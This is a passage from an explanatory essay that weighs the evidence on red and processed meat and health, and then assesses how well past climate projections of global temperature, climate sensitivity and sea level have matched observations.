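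This test can easily reject a real cause. Suppose eating a lot of meat raises the risk of a disease by 10% and eating little fibre raises it by another 10%. A study of meat alone will find a 10% increase, while a study of diets with more meat and less fibre will find 21%. The whole diet has the stronger association even though meat does raise the risk. Johnston and colleagues concede that several small causes together could produce the pattern they found. For processed meat and diabetes, the two confidence intervals also overlap almost completely.

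Many nutrition researchers think GRADE suits drugs better than food. Satija and colleagues argue that randomised trials usually can't test how food affects serious disease over the long term, unless the thing being tested fits in a pill. They argue that large cohort studies are the strongest evidence researchers can realistically get. Others have proposed rating systems built for diet. One, NutriGrade, gives cohort studies points for precision, consistency and dose-response, so good ones can reach a moderate or high rating. Qian and colleagues re-rated the meat evidence with alternative systems in 2020 and found close links between meat, diabetes and mortality, according to *Experts recommend dietary guidelines exclude red and processed meat*, from the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine (PCRM), which campaigns for plant-based diets.

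The rival systems give the same data different ratings. If a trial is impossible, that may be a good reason to act on weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. A better argument for a new system would be that claims it rates highly hold up in trials more often than claims it rates poorly. In the 2025 comparison of trials and cohorts, risk-of-bias ratings didn't predict whether the two agreed, so we can't assume that a nutrition-specific scale would.

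The two sides also disagree about what to compare and which outcomes to count. People who give up beef eat something else, and beans may affect health differently from white bread. *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, from the Nutrition Source at Harvard's school of public health, compares red meat with poultry, fish and legumes and concludes that the healthiest diet would be low in red meat. PCRM adds that cholesterol levels improve when people replace red meat with plant protein. NutriRECS based its advice on diseases and deaths rather than blood measurements, because improvements in those measurements often fail to bring the expected benefit. That happened with beta-carotene, but cholesterol is a much better stand-in for disease, since drugs that lower it have repeatedly reduced heart attacks in trials.

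### One dataset, 1,208 analyses

Researchers who agree on the data and the question still have to decide whom to include, how to divide people by meat intake and which other differences to adjust for. Five such decisions with three options each allow 243 analyses. In a specification-curve analysis, researchers run many defensible versions and look at the full spread of results.

In *Grilling the data* (2024), Wang and colleagues applied this method to unprocessed red meat and death from any cause. The group's leader, Dena Zeraatkar, also co-wrote the NutriRECS guideline. The team found 70 methods of analysis in 15 publications on the subject. The publications' hazard ratios ranged from 0.63 to 2.31, with a median of 1.14, according to a commentary by the physician John Mandrola in The Hospitalist. (A ratio above 1 means more deaths among people who ate more meat.) The methods could be combined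 in far too many ways to run them all, so the team sampled sets of adjustments at random. After discarding analyses with implausibly wide confidence intervals, they had 1,208 analyses left.

They ran all of these on 10,661 participants in an American health survey. The median hazard ratio was 0.94, and half of the results fell between 0.83 and 1.05. The full range was 0.51 to 1.75, so a researcher could have reported that red meat roughly halves the death rate or raises it by three quarters. Only 48 of the analyses (4%) were statistically significant, of which 40 linked red meat to lower mortality and eight to higher mortality.

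Zeraatkar told Mandrola that 4% is about what one would expect if red meat had no effect. That is true on average, but the analyses all use the same people, so they tend to err in the same direction. If by luck a few more meat-eaters than usual survived, hundreds of analyses would shift towards showing a benefit. The 40 to eight split is therefore very weak evidence that meat prolongs life, and the 1,208 analyses contain no more information about chance than one good analysis of the same survey.

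The survey was also too small to settle the question. By the formula for trials given earlier, a comparison of two equal groups needs about 3,500 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in death rates. That is a third of the participants, far more than were likely to die in the few years available. Dinerstein points out in *Red Meat Revelations* that the survey also asked people to recall their diets only once. As with single urine samples, the errors this introduces usually make a real association look smaller.

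Which analyses count as defensible is also a matter of opinion. Every analysis adjusted for age, sex, smoking and energy intake, but other adjustments, such as those for exercise, income and body weight, were included at random. An analysis that doesn't adjust for exercise counts as much towards the median as one that does. And if meat shortens lives partly by making people heavier, adjusting for weight will hide some of the harm.

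The study shows how widely researchers' answers can differ even when they use the same data, as Brian Nosek and colleagues had already found in social science. But it doesn't show that earlier researchers picked the answers they liked, because the earlier studies' median of 1.14 came from other, often much larger, groups of people, and differences in the data could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues also didn't test processed meat or cancer, so their result has little bearing on IARC's strongest claim.

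### The Burden of Proof ratings

Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation wanted a rating that depended less on a panel's judgement. *The Burden of Proof studies* (Zheng, Afshin and colleagues, 2022) describes their method, which estimates the smallest effect reasonably consistent with the data.

They first fit an average curve of risk against intake, without assuming that each extra gram multiplies the risk by the same amount. They remove outlying results and adjust for weaknesses in study design that seem to affect the estimates. Then they estimate the uncertainty around the curve, including both disagreement between studies and chance error within them. For a harmful exposure, they take the 5th percentile. If the model is right, there is only a 5% chance that the true risk is lower than this. Finally, they average this cautious curve over the range of intakes typical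 in the studies and convert the result into stars.

Take unprocessed red meat and heart disease. At 100 g a day, the average relative risk from 11 cohort studies was 1.12, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 0.99 to 1.25. On a log scale, that implies a standard error of about 0.06. The 5th percentile is 1.645 standard errors below the average, which gives

exp(0.113 − 1.645 × 0.06) ≈ 1.01 to 1.02

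Averaged over typical intakes, the cautious estimate is a 1% increase in risk. That is barely enough for two stars out of five, the rating when the cautious estimate is an increase of up to 15%. Smoking and lung cancer get five stars because even the cautious estimate is a 107% increase. Of the 180 pairs of risks and diseases that Zheng and colleagues rated, 112 got one or two stars.

A companion paper, *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat*, combined results for six diseases and found the lowest overall risk at 0 g a day. The uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 200 g, so the data are compatible with a lowest-risk intake anywhere from none to a large steak every day.

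The evidence against processed meat is stronger. Haile, Harding and McGlaughlin (2025) applied the method in *Health effects associated with consumption of processed meat, sugar-sweetened beverages* and trans fats. Their average estimates link 50 g a day to 30% more type 2 diabetes and 26% more colorectal cancer (Green Queen, *No Amount of Processed Meat is ‘Safe’ for Health, Finds Major Review*). The cautious estimates, averaged over intakes up to 57 g, were 11% and 7% (*Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*). If 40 in 1,000 people get colorectal cancer in their lifetime, a 26% increase means about ten extra cases and a 7% increase means about three. Both links got two stars, while the link with heart disease got only one, according to the medical education site PACE-CME. Haile and colleagues still support advice to limit processed meat because these diseases are common.

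The star rating does not separate the size of an effect from the certainty that it exists. A food proven to raise the risk of cancer by exactly 10% would still get two stars, the same as a food with a larger but less certain association. A cautious estimate is also a poor forecast. The average curve gives the most likely number of cancers, provided that confounding has not distorted it.

That proviso matters because "cautious" here covers only the uncertainty that the method can detect. If heavy meat-eaters were less healthy in every cohort for reasons nobody measured, the studies would agree closely and the 5th percentile would look reassuringly high. Other critics think the method treats meat too harshly. *Unacceptable use of substandard metrics in policy decisions* highlights a step that can force a risk curve to move in only one direction. If the curve can only rise, it has to be lowest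 at zero, whatever benefits a little meat might have. *Reply to: Concerns about the Burden of Proof studies* (Aravkin, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023), which responds to a different set of critics, defends the flexible curves as a way to avoid stronger assumptions about shape. The flexibility mattered for processed meat because risk rose fastest at intakes of about a serving a day or less. The earlier figure of three cases for three servings a week assumed a steady rise, so it may be too low.

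### The argument over interests

Within days of the NutriRECS guideline, *The New York Times* reported that its lead author, Bradley Johnston, had led an earlier review that criticised advice to eat less sugar. The International Life Sciences Institute, which food companies support, had paid for that review. Johnston had declared no conflicts of interest in the meat paper. He replied that the money had come in 2015, before the three-year period the disclosure form covered, and that he no longer had any relationship with the institute.

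The journal later corrected *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* to add a grant that did fall within the three years. The grant was for research on dietary fats and came from Texas A&M AgriLife Research, an agency partly funded by the beef industry. The guideline itself had no outside funder, and NutriRECS had screened panel candidates for financial and intellectual conflicts and turned one away.

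Johnston should have declared the grant, and it gave readers good reason to look harder at the guideline. But they can't tell from the funding which step, if any, was wrong. The panel published its votes, estimates and reasons, and its associations point the same way as IARC's. Its weakest steps, such as the comparison with whole diets, would be just as weak if Johnston had never received food industry money. Some of the panel's critics also had commitments, including PCRM, which campaigns for plant-based diets.

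### The American guidelines for 2025 to 2030

The US government published its current dietary guidelines in January 2026. They recommend that adults eat 1.2 to 1.6 g of protein a day for each kilogram of body weight, compared with a long-standing recommended minimum of 0.8 g. For someone who weighs 70 kg, that is 84 to 112 g instead of 56 g. The recommended sources include red meat, eggs, poultry, seafood, beans and nuts. The guidelines also recommend avoiding highly processed foods, and they keep the limit on saturated fat at 10% of calories.

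In December 2024, a committee of outside scientists had recommended nearly the opposite emphasis, with more beans, peas and lentils and less red and processed meat. One member, the Stanford nutrition researcher Christopher Gardner, said he was very disappointed to see red meat at the top of the new food pyramid. The American Medical Association praised the advice on highly processed food. The American Heart Association also welcomed that advice but warned that the advice on red meat could lead people to exceed the limit on saturated fat. It urged people to favour plant proteins, seafood and lean meat until there is more research on how much protein they need and from which sources.

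## Global temperature: projections that mostly held

Climate scientists have only one Earth to study, so they cannot run the kind of controlled trial that refuted the predictions about beta-carotene. But they have published projections of the Earth's average surface temperature since 1970, and enough time has passed to compare the older ones with thermometer readings.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They looked for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentrations they were based on, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17. The earliest models calculated only how much energy the whole planet gains and loses, while some later ones also simulated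 the atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid.

The team compared each projection with five temperature records, from the year it was published to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came first. They left a 2007 IPCC projection out of their main results because ten years of data was too little to judge it.

### Ten matches, or fourteen

Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed rate of warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed rates included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

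A projection can pass this test just because the data are too noisy to reveal an error, so the team also gave each one a skill score. For a rate of warming, the score is roughly

skill = 1 − (size of the error / observed rate)

If the world warms by 0.20°C a decade and a model projected 0.26°C, the error is 0.06°C and the skill is 0.7. A perfect projection scores 1 and a projection of no change scores 0. The average skill was 0.69, so a typical projection got the rate wrong by about 30%.

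A projection can miss because the model responds too strongly or too weakly to greenhouse gases, or because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre (W/m²). They divided the warming (ΔT) by the rise in human-caused forcing (ΔF) and multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

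implied transient response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

If the world warms by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1.0 W/m², the implied transient response is 1.85°C per doubling of CO2. The response is called transient because the oceans are still absorbing heat, and the eventual warming will be greater. Suppose a model had projected 0.8°C over the same period because it used a forcing increase of 1.6 W/m². That is 60% too much warming, but the implied response is still 1.85°C, so the error came from the emissions forecast rather than the modelled climate response.

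By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations.

| Projection | Years compared | Skill for temperature over time | Skill after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Benson, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
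| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
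| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The adjustment produced four more matches but left the average skill at 0.69, because it raised eight scores, lowered eight and left one unchanged. The extra matches arose partly because nobody knows past forcing exactly, especially the cooling from aerosols (fine particles, many of them from burning coal and oil). This uncertainty can widen the margin of error, which makes the test easier to pass. Manabe's projection, for example, still counted as a match after its score fell from 0.84 to 0.51. The unadjusted scores are therefore stronger evidence that the projections were good.

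Some of the 1970s projections were also lucky. The modelers assumed that the planet warms instantly. The oceans actually delay the warming, so the models warmed too much for a given forcing. The modelers also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors partly cancelled. Mitchell got the temperature almost exactly right with a model that was much too sensitive. John Sawyer of the UK's Met Office expected 0.6°C of warming between 1969 and 2000, and the records show 0.51 to 0.56°C, according to *How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather, 2017). Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the 2020 comparison, calls Sawyer's accuracy "somewhat fortuitous" in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019).

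### Hansen's three scenarios

The most disputed projections come from the NASA scientist James Hansen, who presented them to the US Congress in 1988. In *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (1988), Hansen, Fung and colleagues ran one model with three scenarios for greenhouse gases. In scenario A, emissions grew exponentially, which the paper said would eventually be "on the high side of reality". Scenario B had slower growth, and the paper called it "perhaps the most plausible". Scenario C assumed drastic cuts that kept forcing roughly constant after 2000.

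Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred between 1988 and 2017. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more halocarbons, a group of industrial gases that the Montreal Protocol later restricted. Dividing one by the other gives

1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

so the model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. The wrong forcing accounts for slightly more than half of the miss. The rest could be chance, since a 21% error is within the margin of uncertainty, but the model was probably too sensitive as well. It would eventually have warmed by 4.2°C after a doubling of carbon dioxide, compared with today's best estimate of about 3°C.

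The same calculation gives odd results for the other scenarios. Scenario A's skill of 0.38 implies about 62% too much warming, but its forcing grew 97% faster than the actual forcing. Per unit of forcing, the model therefore appears to warm 18% too little in scenario A, but about 72% too much in scenario C. Hansen used the same model for both, so the difference comes from the adjustment. The oceans lag further behind when forcing rises very fast, which makes the implied response look low. If forcing stops rising, the planet keeps warming from earlier emissions, so the response looks high. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment works well only when the assumed forcing is fairly close to the actual forcing.

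The policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr, commenting on Schmidt's article, said the comparison confirmed that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He did not blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but he thought scenarios A and B had both come close enough on carbon dioxide to be fair tests, and temperatures had risen less than either projected. Another commenter replied that the total forcing and the warming were both between those in scenarios B and C.

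The reply is right about what a fair test requires, but Pielke has a point about the model. The size of the adjustment depends on whose estimate of forcing we use. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2009) estimated that scenario B's forcing growth was only about 10% too high. That estimate covered fewer years, but if it held through 2017, the model would have warmed 40% too much per unit of forcing, rather than 21%.

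Scenario B looks better now than it did in 2017. According to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, NASA's temperature record warmed by 0.23°C a decade from 1984 to 2025, compared with 0.35°C in scenario A, 0.29°C in B and 0.15°C in C. Scenario B therefore overestimated the rate of warming by about 26%, but someone who planned for it in 1988 would have been much less wrong than someone who planned for no warming.

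### Why global temperature was predictable

Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and they can calculate the size of the effect from laboratory measurements. Climate scientists therefore already knew the direction and rough size of the effect, whereas a nutrition researcher has to infer from the data whether a food does anything at all.

The cause was also strong and steady. The carbon dioxide level rises year after year, and the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can measure the "dose" accurately at a single station. According to George Tselioudis, another commenter on Schmidt's article, greenhouse gases outweighed natural variation so much over 50 years that even models with no real ocean circulation could capture the trend.

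Averaging over the globe helps because much of the weather only moves heat around. A mild winter in Europe can coincide with a harsh one in Canada, and the two partly cancel. The main exception from year to year is El Niño, a recurring pattern in the tropical Pacific that releases ocean heat into the air and temporarily warms the planet. Its counterpart, La Niña, has the opposite effect.

Forecasters also learn the outcome quickly and with little error. The World Meteorological Organization (2026) combined eight datasets and found that 2025 was 1.44°C warmer than the average for 1850 to 1900, give or take 0.13°C. Six of the datasets use readings from weather stations, ships and buoys, and two combine observations with a weather model. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about how warm the nineteenth century was. Hausfather (2026) put the datasets on a common baseline in *State of the climate*,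 and their figures for 2025 ranged only from 1.39 to 1.47°C. The world has warmed by more than 1°C since 1970, over ten times that spread.

The eight datasets share many of the same thermometers, so their agreement does not rule out a common error. Satellites provide a separate check by measuring the air a few kilometres up. All three satellite records show warming, with 2025 the second-warmest year, but only one shows warming about as fast as at the surface. The other two show considerably slower warming in recent years.

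### Objections to the comparison

Adjusting for forcing is hard to dismiss as an excuse for failed forecasts. The modellers had published their assumptions in advance, scientists estimate actual forcing largely from measurements of gases, and half of the scores that changed got worse. Even without the adjustment, ten of the 17 projections matched observations. But for someone who wanted to know how warm 2017 would be, a wrong guess about emissions was just as bad as a faulty model.

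Critics also say that modellers tune their models to past temperatures. Modellers cannot calculate some processes directly, such as the behaviour of clouds, so they have to choose settings for them, and knowing the temperature record can influence those choices. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence for a model. But tuning cannot explain the matches here, because the comparison used only temperatures from after each projection appeared. In the early 1970s, tuning would have pushed projections towards cooling, since scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. Wally Broecker of Columbia University wrote in 1975 that the cooling would give way to pronounced warming "within a decade or so", and it did.

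The later projections were easier to get right, because by 2001 anyone could have done fairly well by extending the existing warming trend in a straight line. The skill score compares models only with a forecast of no change, and any projected warming of less than twice the actual rate beats that. It doesn't show whether the IPCC's model would have done better than a straight-line trend.

The team's rule selected papers by what they contained, not by how well their projections turned out, and the table includes some bad misses. Rasool and Schneider's projection scored 0.19, largely because of errors in calculating the effect of carbon dioxide, which Schneider corrected in 1975. The rule would still have excluded any paper that predicted cooling without giving a path for carbon dioxide. Schmidt works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's projections, so he had an interest in the result,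 but the team published its data and code for others to check.

A more serious problem is that the 17 projections are closer to one long test of a shared theory than to 17 independent tests. Five came from Hansen's group, and all 17 concern the same planet over overlapping decades. If natural variation added some warming in those decades, it affected every comparison.

Global temperature is also the easiest climate variable to predict, for the reasons given above, so success here is weak evidence that models can predict rainfall in Kenya or storms in the Atlantic. Spencer (2026) argues in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* that models have failed badly on the temperature of the air above the tropics. Even if he is right, the surface projections still held. Accurate projections of global temperature are useful because governments use it to set their climate targets.

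### The slowdown of 1998 to 2012

From about 1998 to 2012 the world warmed more slowly than most models had projected, and some critics concluded that global warming had stopped. Fifteen years is too short to estimate the trend precisely. With year-to-year noise of 0.1°C, the formula given earlier puts the standard error of a 15-year trend at 0.06°C a decade, or about 0.10°C if neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.5. If the true trend is 0.2°C a decade, a 15-year record could show anything from no warming to 0.4°C a decade.

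Starting in 1998 also flattened the trend, because a strong El Niño had made that year exceptionally hot and a line that begins at a peak tends to slope less steeply. Someone who searches a long record for its flattest 15 years will usually find a flat stretch, even if the underlying rate of warming never changes.

Researchers later found several causes for the gap between models and observations. Buoys were replacing ships as the main source of ocean temperatures, and they read slightly cooler, which hid some of the warming. According to Hausfather, Medhaug and colleagues pointed to natural variation in the Pacific, small volcanic eruptions and a weaker sun. Some critics and scientists had also compared modeled air temperatures for the whole globe with observations that use water temperatures over the oceans. Models from about 2011 warmed 16% faster than the observations between 1970 and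 2016, but only 9% faster when researchers used water temperatures over the oceans for both.

These explanations came after the event, and later temperatures are better evidence that the slowdown was temporary. The 11 years from 2015 to 2025 were the 11 warmest on record in all eight datasets.

From 2011 to 2025 the world warmed by about 0.4°C a decade, according to a December 2025 analysis by Hausfather, reprinted as Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. The 2011 models now project too little warming, and the gap between them and observations is larger than it was in 2012, when they projected too much. Anyone who rejected the models in 2012 because of that gap should, by the same reasoning, reject them now.

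Neither conclusion is safe, because 2011 had a strong La Niña and 2024 had an El Niño, which makes the recent trend look steeper. Hausfather thinks the human-caused rate is closer to 0.3°C a decade, still faster than the roughly 0.2°C typical since 1970. In March 2026 Foster and Rahmstorf reported a statistically significant acceleration, and Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, asks what that acceleration means for the future. The acceleration is probably real, but it is too early to say how much of it will last.

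### Models and observations up to late 2026

Hausfather's December analysis compared three generations of models with observations through 2025. "Faster than the models" in the last column means the observed trend exceeded at least 95% of the model trends.

| Models run in about | Model warming since 1970 | Observed warming in recent decades |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About the same as observed | Faster than the models for trends that start after about 2002 to 2004 |
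| 2011 | About 10% faster than observed | Faster than the models over the past 18 years |
| 2020 | About 23% faster than observed | Slightly faster than the model average |

Most of the period since 1970 had already happened when these models ran, so the middle column mainly tests how well they reproduce the past. For the 2004 and 2011 models, the last column is closer to a real forecast, and the world warmed faster over that period than they projected. The 2020 models match recent years better but the whole period worse, because some of them respond too strongly to carbon dioxide. The IPCC therefore gave those models less weight in its main projection. Observed temperatures from 2023 to 2025 were above that projection's central estimate but generally within its range.

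2026 has been hotter than forecasters expected. In January, Hausfather predicted about 1.4°C. Hausfather (2026) reported in *The Strongest El Niño Ever* that by July, seasonal models gave a roughly 90% chance of the strongest El Niño on record. The Pacific broke the daily record in September. The November update of Hausfather's *State of the climate* (2026) raised the estimate for the year to 1.52°C, with a 67% chance that it would be hotter than 2024.

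B.T.'s *November slog global varmerekord* (2026), citing the European Union's Copernicus service, reports that October was the hottest on record, at 1.75°C above pre-industrial levels, and that November reached 2.05°C, the first month above 2°C. The November data are preliminary. The first nine months averaged about 1.45°C. If December matches November, the year will average roughly 1.6°C, though this calculation mixes datasets.

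One such year doesn't show that the long-term projections were too low. The averages of the 2004 and 2011 models pass 1.5°C in about 2030, but El Niños occur at different times in different model runs, so averaging largely removes them. A single real year should be compared with the spread of individual runs. The Paris Agreement's limits of 1.5 and 2°C refer to long-term warming, so a month at 2.05°C does not breach them. El Niño usually affects global temperature most in the following year, and Hausfather expects 2027 to reach about 1.7°C, with a 96% chance of being the warmest year on record.

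## Climate quantities that remain hard to predict

Climate scientists predict global temperature better than other quantities. They have had more trouble predicting how far warming will eventually go, how fast ice sheets will melt and which regions will warm or dry the most. Their projections also depend on how much coal, oil and gas people will burn, which they can't calculate from physics.

### Climate sensitivity and clouds

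Climate sensitivity is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause once the oceans have finished warming. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC still gave that range in 2013, according to Skeptical Science, and didn't narrow its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C until 2021. Nobody can check these estimates directly, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled and the oceans will take centuries to finish warming.

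Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 W/m², by a slightly higher estimate than the 3.7 used earlier. The planet then warms until it loses that much extra energy to space, so

climate sensitivity = 4 / λ

where λ is the extra energy, in W/m², that the planet loses for each degree of warming. If λ is 1.3, the sensitivity is 3.1°C. That was the central estimate of a 2020 assessment by the World Climate Research Programme, which informed the IPCC's range, as Cooper (2024) explains.

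Clouds make λ hard to estimate. Low clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin ones mostly trap heat. If warming breaks up low clouds, more sunlight gets through and λ falls. Models can't calculate this directly, because their grid cells are often about 100 km across, much bigger than most clouds. The 2020 assessment estimated that clouds reduce λ by 0.45, with a 90% range from −0.09 to 0.99. With everything else held fixed, that range gives very different sensitivities:

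| Reduction in λ from clouds | λ | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | 1.84 | 2.2°C |
| 0.45 | 1.30 | 3.1°C |
| 0.99 | 0.76 | 5.3°C |

The steps in the first column are equal, but the first step adds 0.9°C to the sensitivity and the second adds 2.2°C, because λ is in the denominator. This makes high sensitivities harder to rule out than low ones.

The IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity by combining three kinds of evidence. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) lists them: studies of clouds and other feedbacks, the Earth's energy budget since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. The historical record makes a sensitivity below 2°C hard to believe, but it excludes high values less well, because aerosols may have hidden some of the warming. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity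 and recent record-breaking warm years*, point out that a model with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling can match past warming as well as a model with low sensitivity and weak cooling. Ancient climates help here, because the changes were large and there were no industrial aerosols. At the peak of the last ice age, the world was about 6°C colder than before industrialisation.

### Two estimates from 2026

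Evidence from ancient climates is also hard to interpret. The Pliocene, about three million years ago, had roughly as much carbon dioxide as today. Recent reconstructions make it about 4.1°C warmer than pre-industrial times, instead of the 3°C that researchers previously assumed. The forcing was about 3.9 W/m², which gives a feedback parameter λ (forcing divided by warming) of about 1 and a climate sensitivity of about 4°C.

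But Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, argue that this calculation is misleading because the Pliocene also had smaller ice sheets, more vegetation and different coastlines. These differences especially warmed the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean, and the extra warmth there broke up low clouds. Carbon dioxide alone warms the oceans more evenly. The same average warming changes clouds by different amounts depending on where it happens, which researchers call a pattern effect. Using five atmospheric models, the team estimated that λ is about 0.37 higher for modern warming than for Pliocene warming, which gives a climate sensitivity of 4/1.37, or 2.9°C. After they made a similar correction for the last ice age and added the other evidence, their estimate was 2.8°C (90% range 2.1 to 4.0°C).

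The correction has a standard error of 0.32, nearly as large as the correction itself, and it depends on how well models simulate clouds, which is the original problem. The correction had the same direction in all five models.

*Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity* (Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi, 2026) used satellite data from 2002 to 2023 to measure how clouds respond to conditions such as surface temperature, humidity and wind. It then applied those responses to the conditions that models project for a warmer world. By this estimate, clouds reduce λ by 0.64 instead of 0.45. Combined with historical and ancient evidence, this gave a higher sensitivity of 3.35°C (90% range 2.46 to 4.98°C). The range is slightly wider than that of the 2020 assessment, even though the cloud estimate is more precise, because a smaller λ magnifies the remaining uncertainty.

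The estimate of climate sensitivity also depended on what was combined with the cloud data. Using 16 climate models, and no evidence from historical or ancient climates, gave about 4.6°C. Using 46 models gave 3.7°C, largely because the 16 were already skewed towards high sensitivity.

The two teams' best estimates differ by about half a degree, and each lies well inside the other's range. Some other evidence supports the higher estimate. Myhre and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy balance and concluded that the lower half of the IPCC's range had become less likely, according to CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*. A theoretical calculation, *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026), gives a value close to 3°C. That was also the middle of Charney's range,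 so 47 years of work have narrowed the range much more than they have moved its centre.

### Models that ran too hot

The models that research groups ran for the IPCC's 2021 report disagreed more than their predecessors about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, with estimates from 1.8 to 5.6°C. About 20% of them produced warming of 5°C or more, as Hausfather explains in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*. BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* attributes the change to more sophisticated treatment of ice, water and clouds.

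Better physics can make a model's forecasts worse if the model has two errors that offset each other, because correcting one exposes the other. Wilson Kemsley and colleagues found that several models get the overall effect of high clouds about right for the wrong physical reasons.

Climate scientists used to give every leading model equal weight, a practice that Parker calls "model democracy" in *Climate Science* (2024). Suppose five models have sensitivities of 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5 and 5.5°C. Their average is 3.5°C, but it would be 3°C without the last model. In 2021 the IPCC gave the hot models less weight and combined the rest with observed warming and separate estimates of sensitivity. According to the magazine Reason, this lowered its projections by 0.2 to 0.7°C, depending on the scenario.

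The IPCC's adjusted figures cover global temperature, but someone studying floods in one river basin needs daily rainfall, which only the models supply. Hot models can therefore still distort research on local impacts. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* describes this problem, and *Climate simulations* (2022) urges other researchers to weight models as the IPCC did.

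Researchers now disagree about whether the IPCC was right to discount the hot models. The dispute concerns the transient response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The IPCC's best estimate was 1.8°C, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.4°C. Models that warm quickly in simulations of recent decades also tend to have a high transient response, so researchers can fit a line through the models and find the value that matches observed warming. Using 31 models and data up to 2024, Boardman and colleagues estimated 1.81°C, with a range of 1.28 to 2.33°C that still excludes the hottest models.

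Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, disagree. They estimate that natural variation held down warming between 1981 and 2014, the period that an influential earlier study used to judge the models. Gyuleva calls this "really bad luck" in Aris (2026), *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. Her team also compared the models with satellite measurements since 2001 of how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how much heat it emits, and hot models matched those trends better. Their revised range for the transient response is 1.9 to 2.6°C.

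That range looks more precise than it is, because it is only the overlap between the team's temperature and satellite estimates. Surface temperatures since 1981 gave 1.2 to 2.2°C before the team removed natural variation, while the satellite trends gave 1.8 to 3.0°C. The overlap narrows as the two ranges move apart, so a serious conflict between them would look like a precise answer. No model reproduced both the temperature trend since 1981 and the satellite trend since 2001, which suggests that something is wrong with all of them. Gyuleva wants confirmation from other sources. Her team has good grounds for reconsidering the hot models, but not yet for preferring them.

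### Sea level: a good total from the wrong parts

In 1996 the IPCC projected that sea level would most likely rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years. It rose by about 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, which summarises a 2025 paper by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues.

The projection was less accurate about the causes of the rise than about the total. It underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, but the total was only about 1 cm too low, so the projected contributions from everything else, mainly glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater, must together have been about 1 cm too high. The Antarctic Environments Portal attributes 15% of the rise between 1993 and 2018 to Greenland and 8% to Antarctica. If those shares held for the full 9 cm, the ice sheets added about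 2 cm, so the IPCC expected almost nothing from them.

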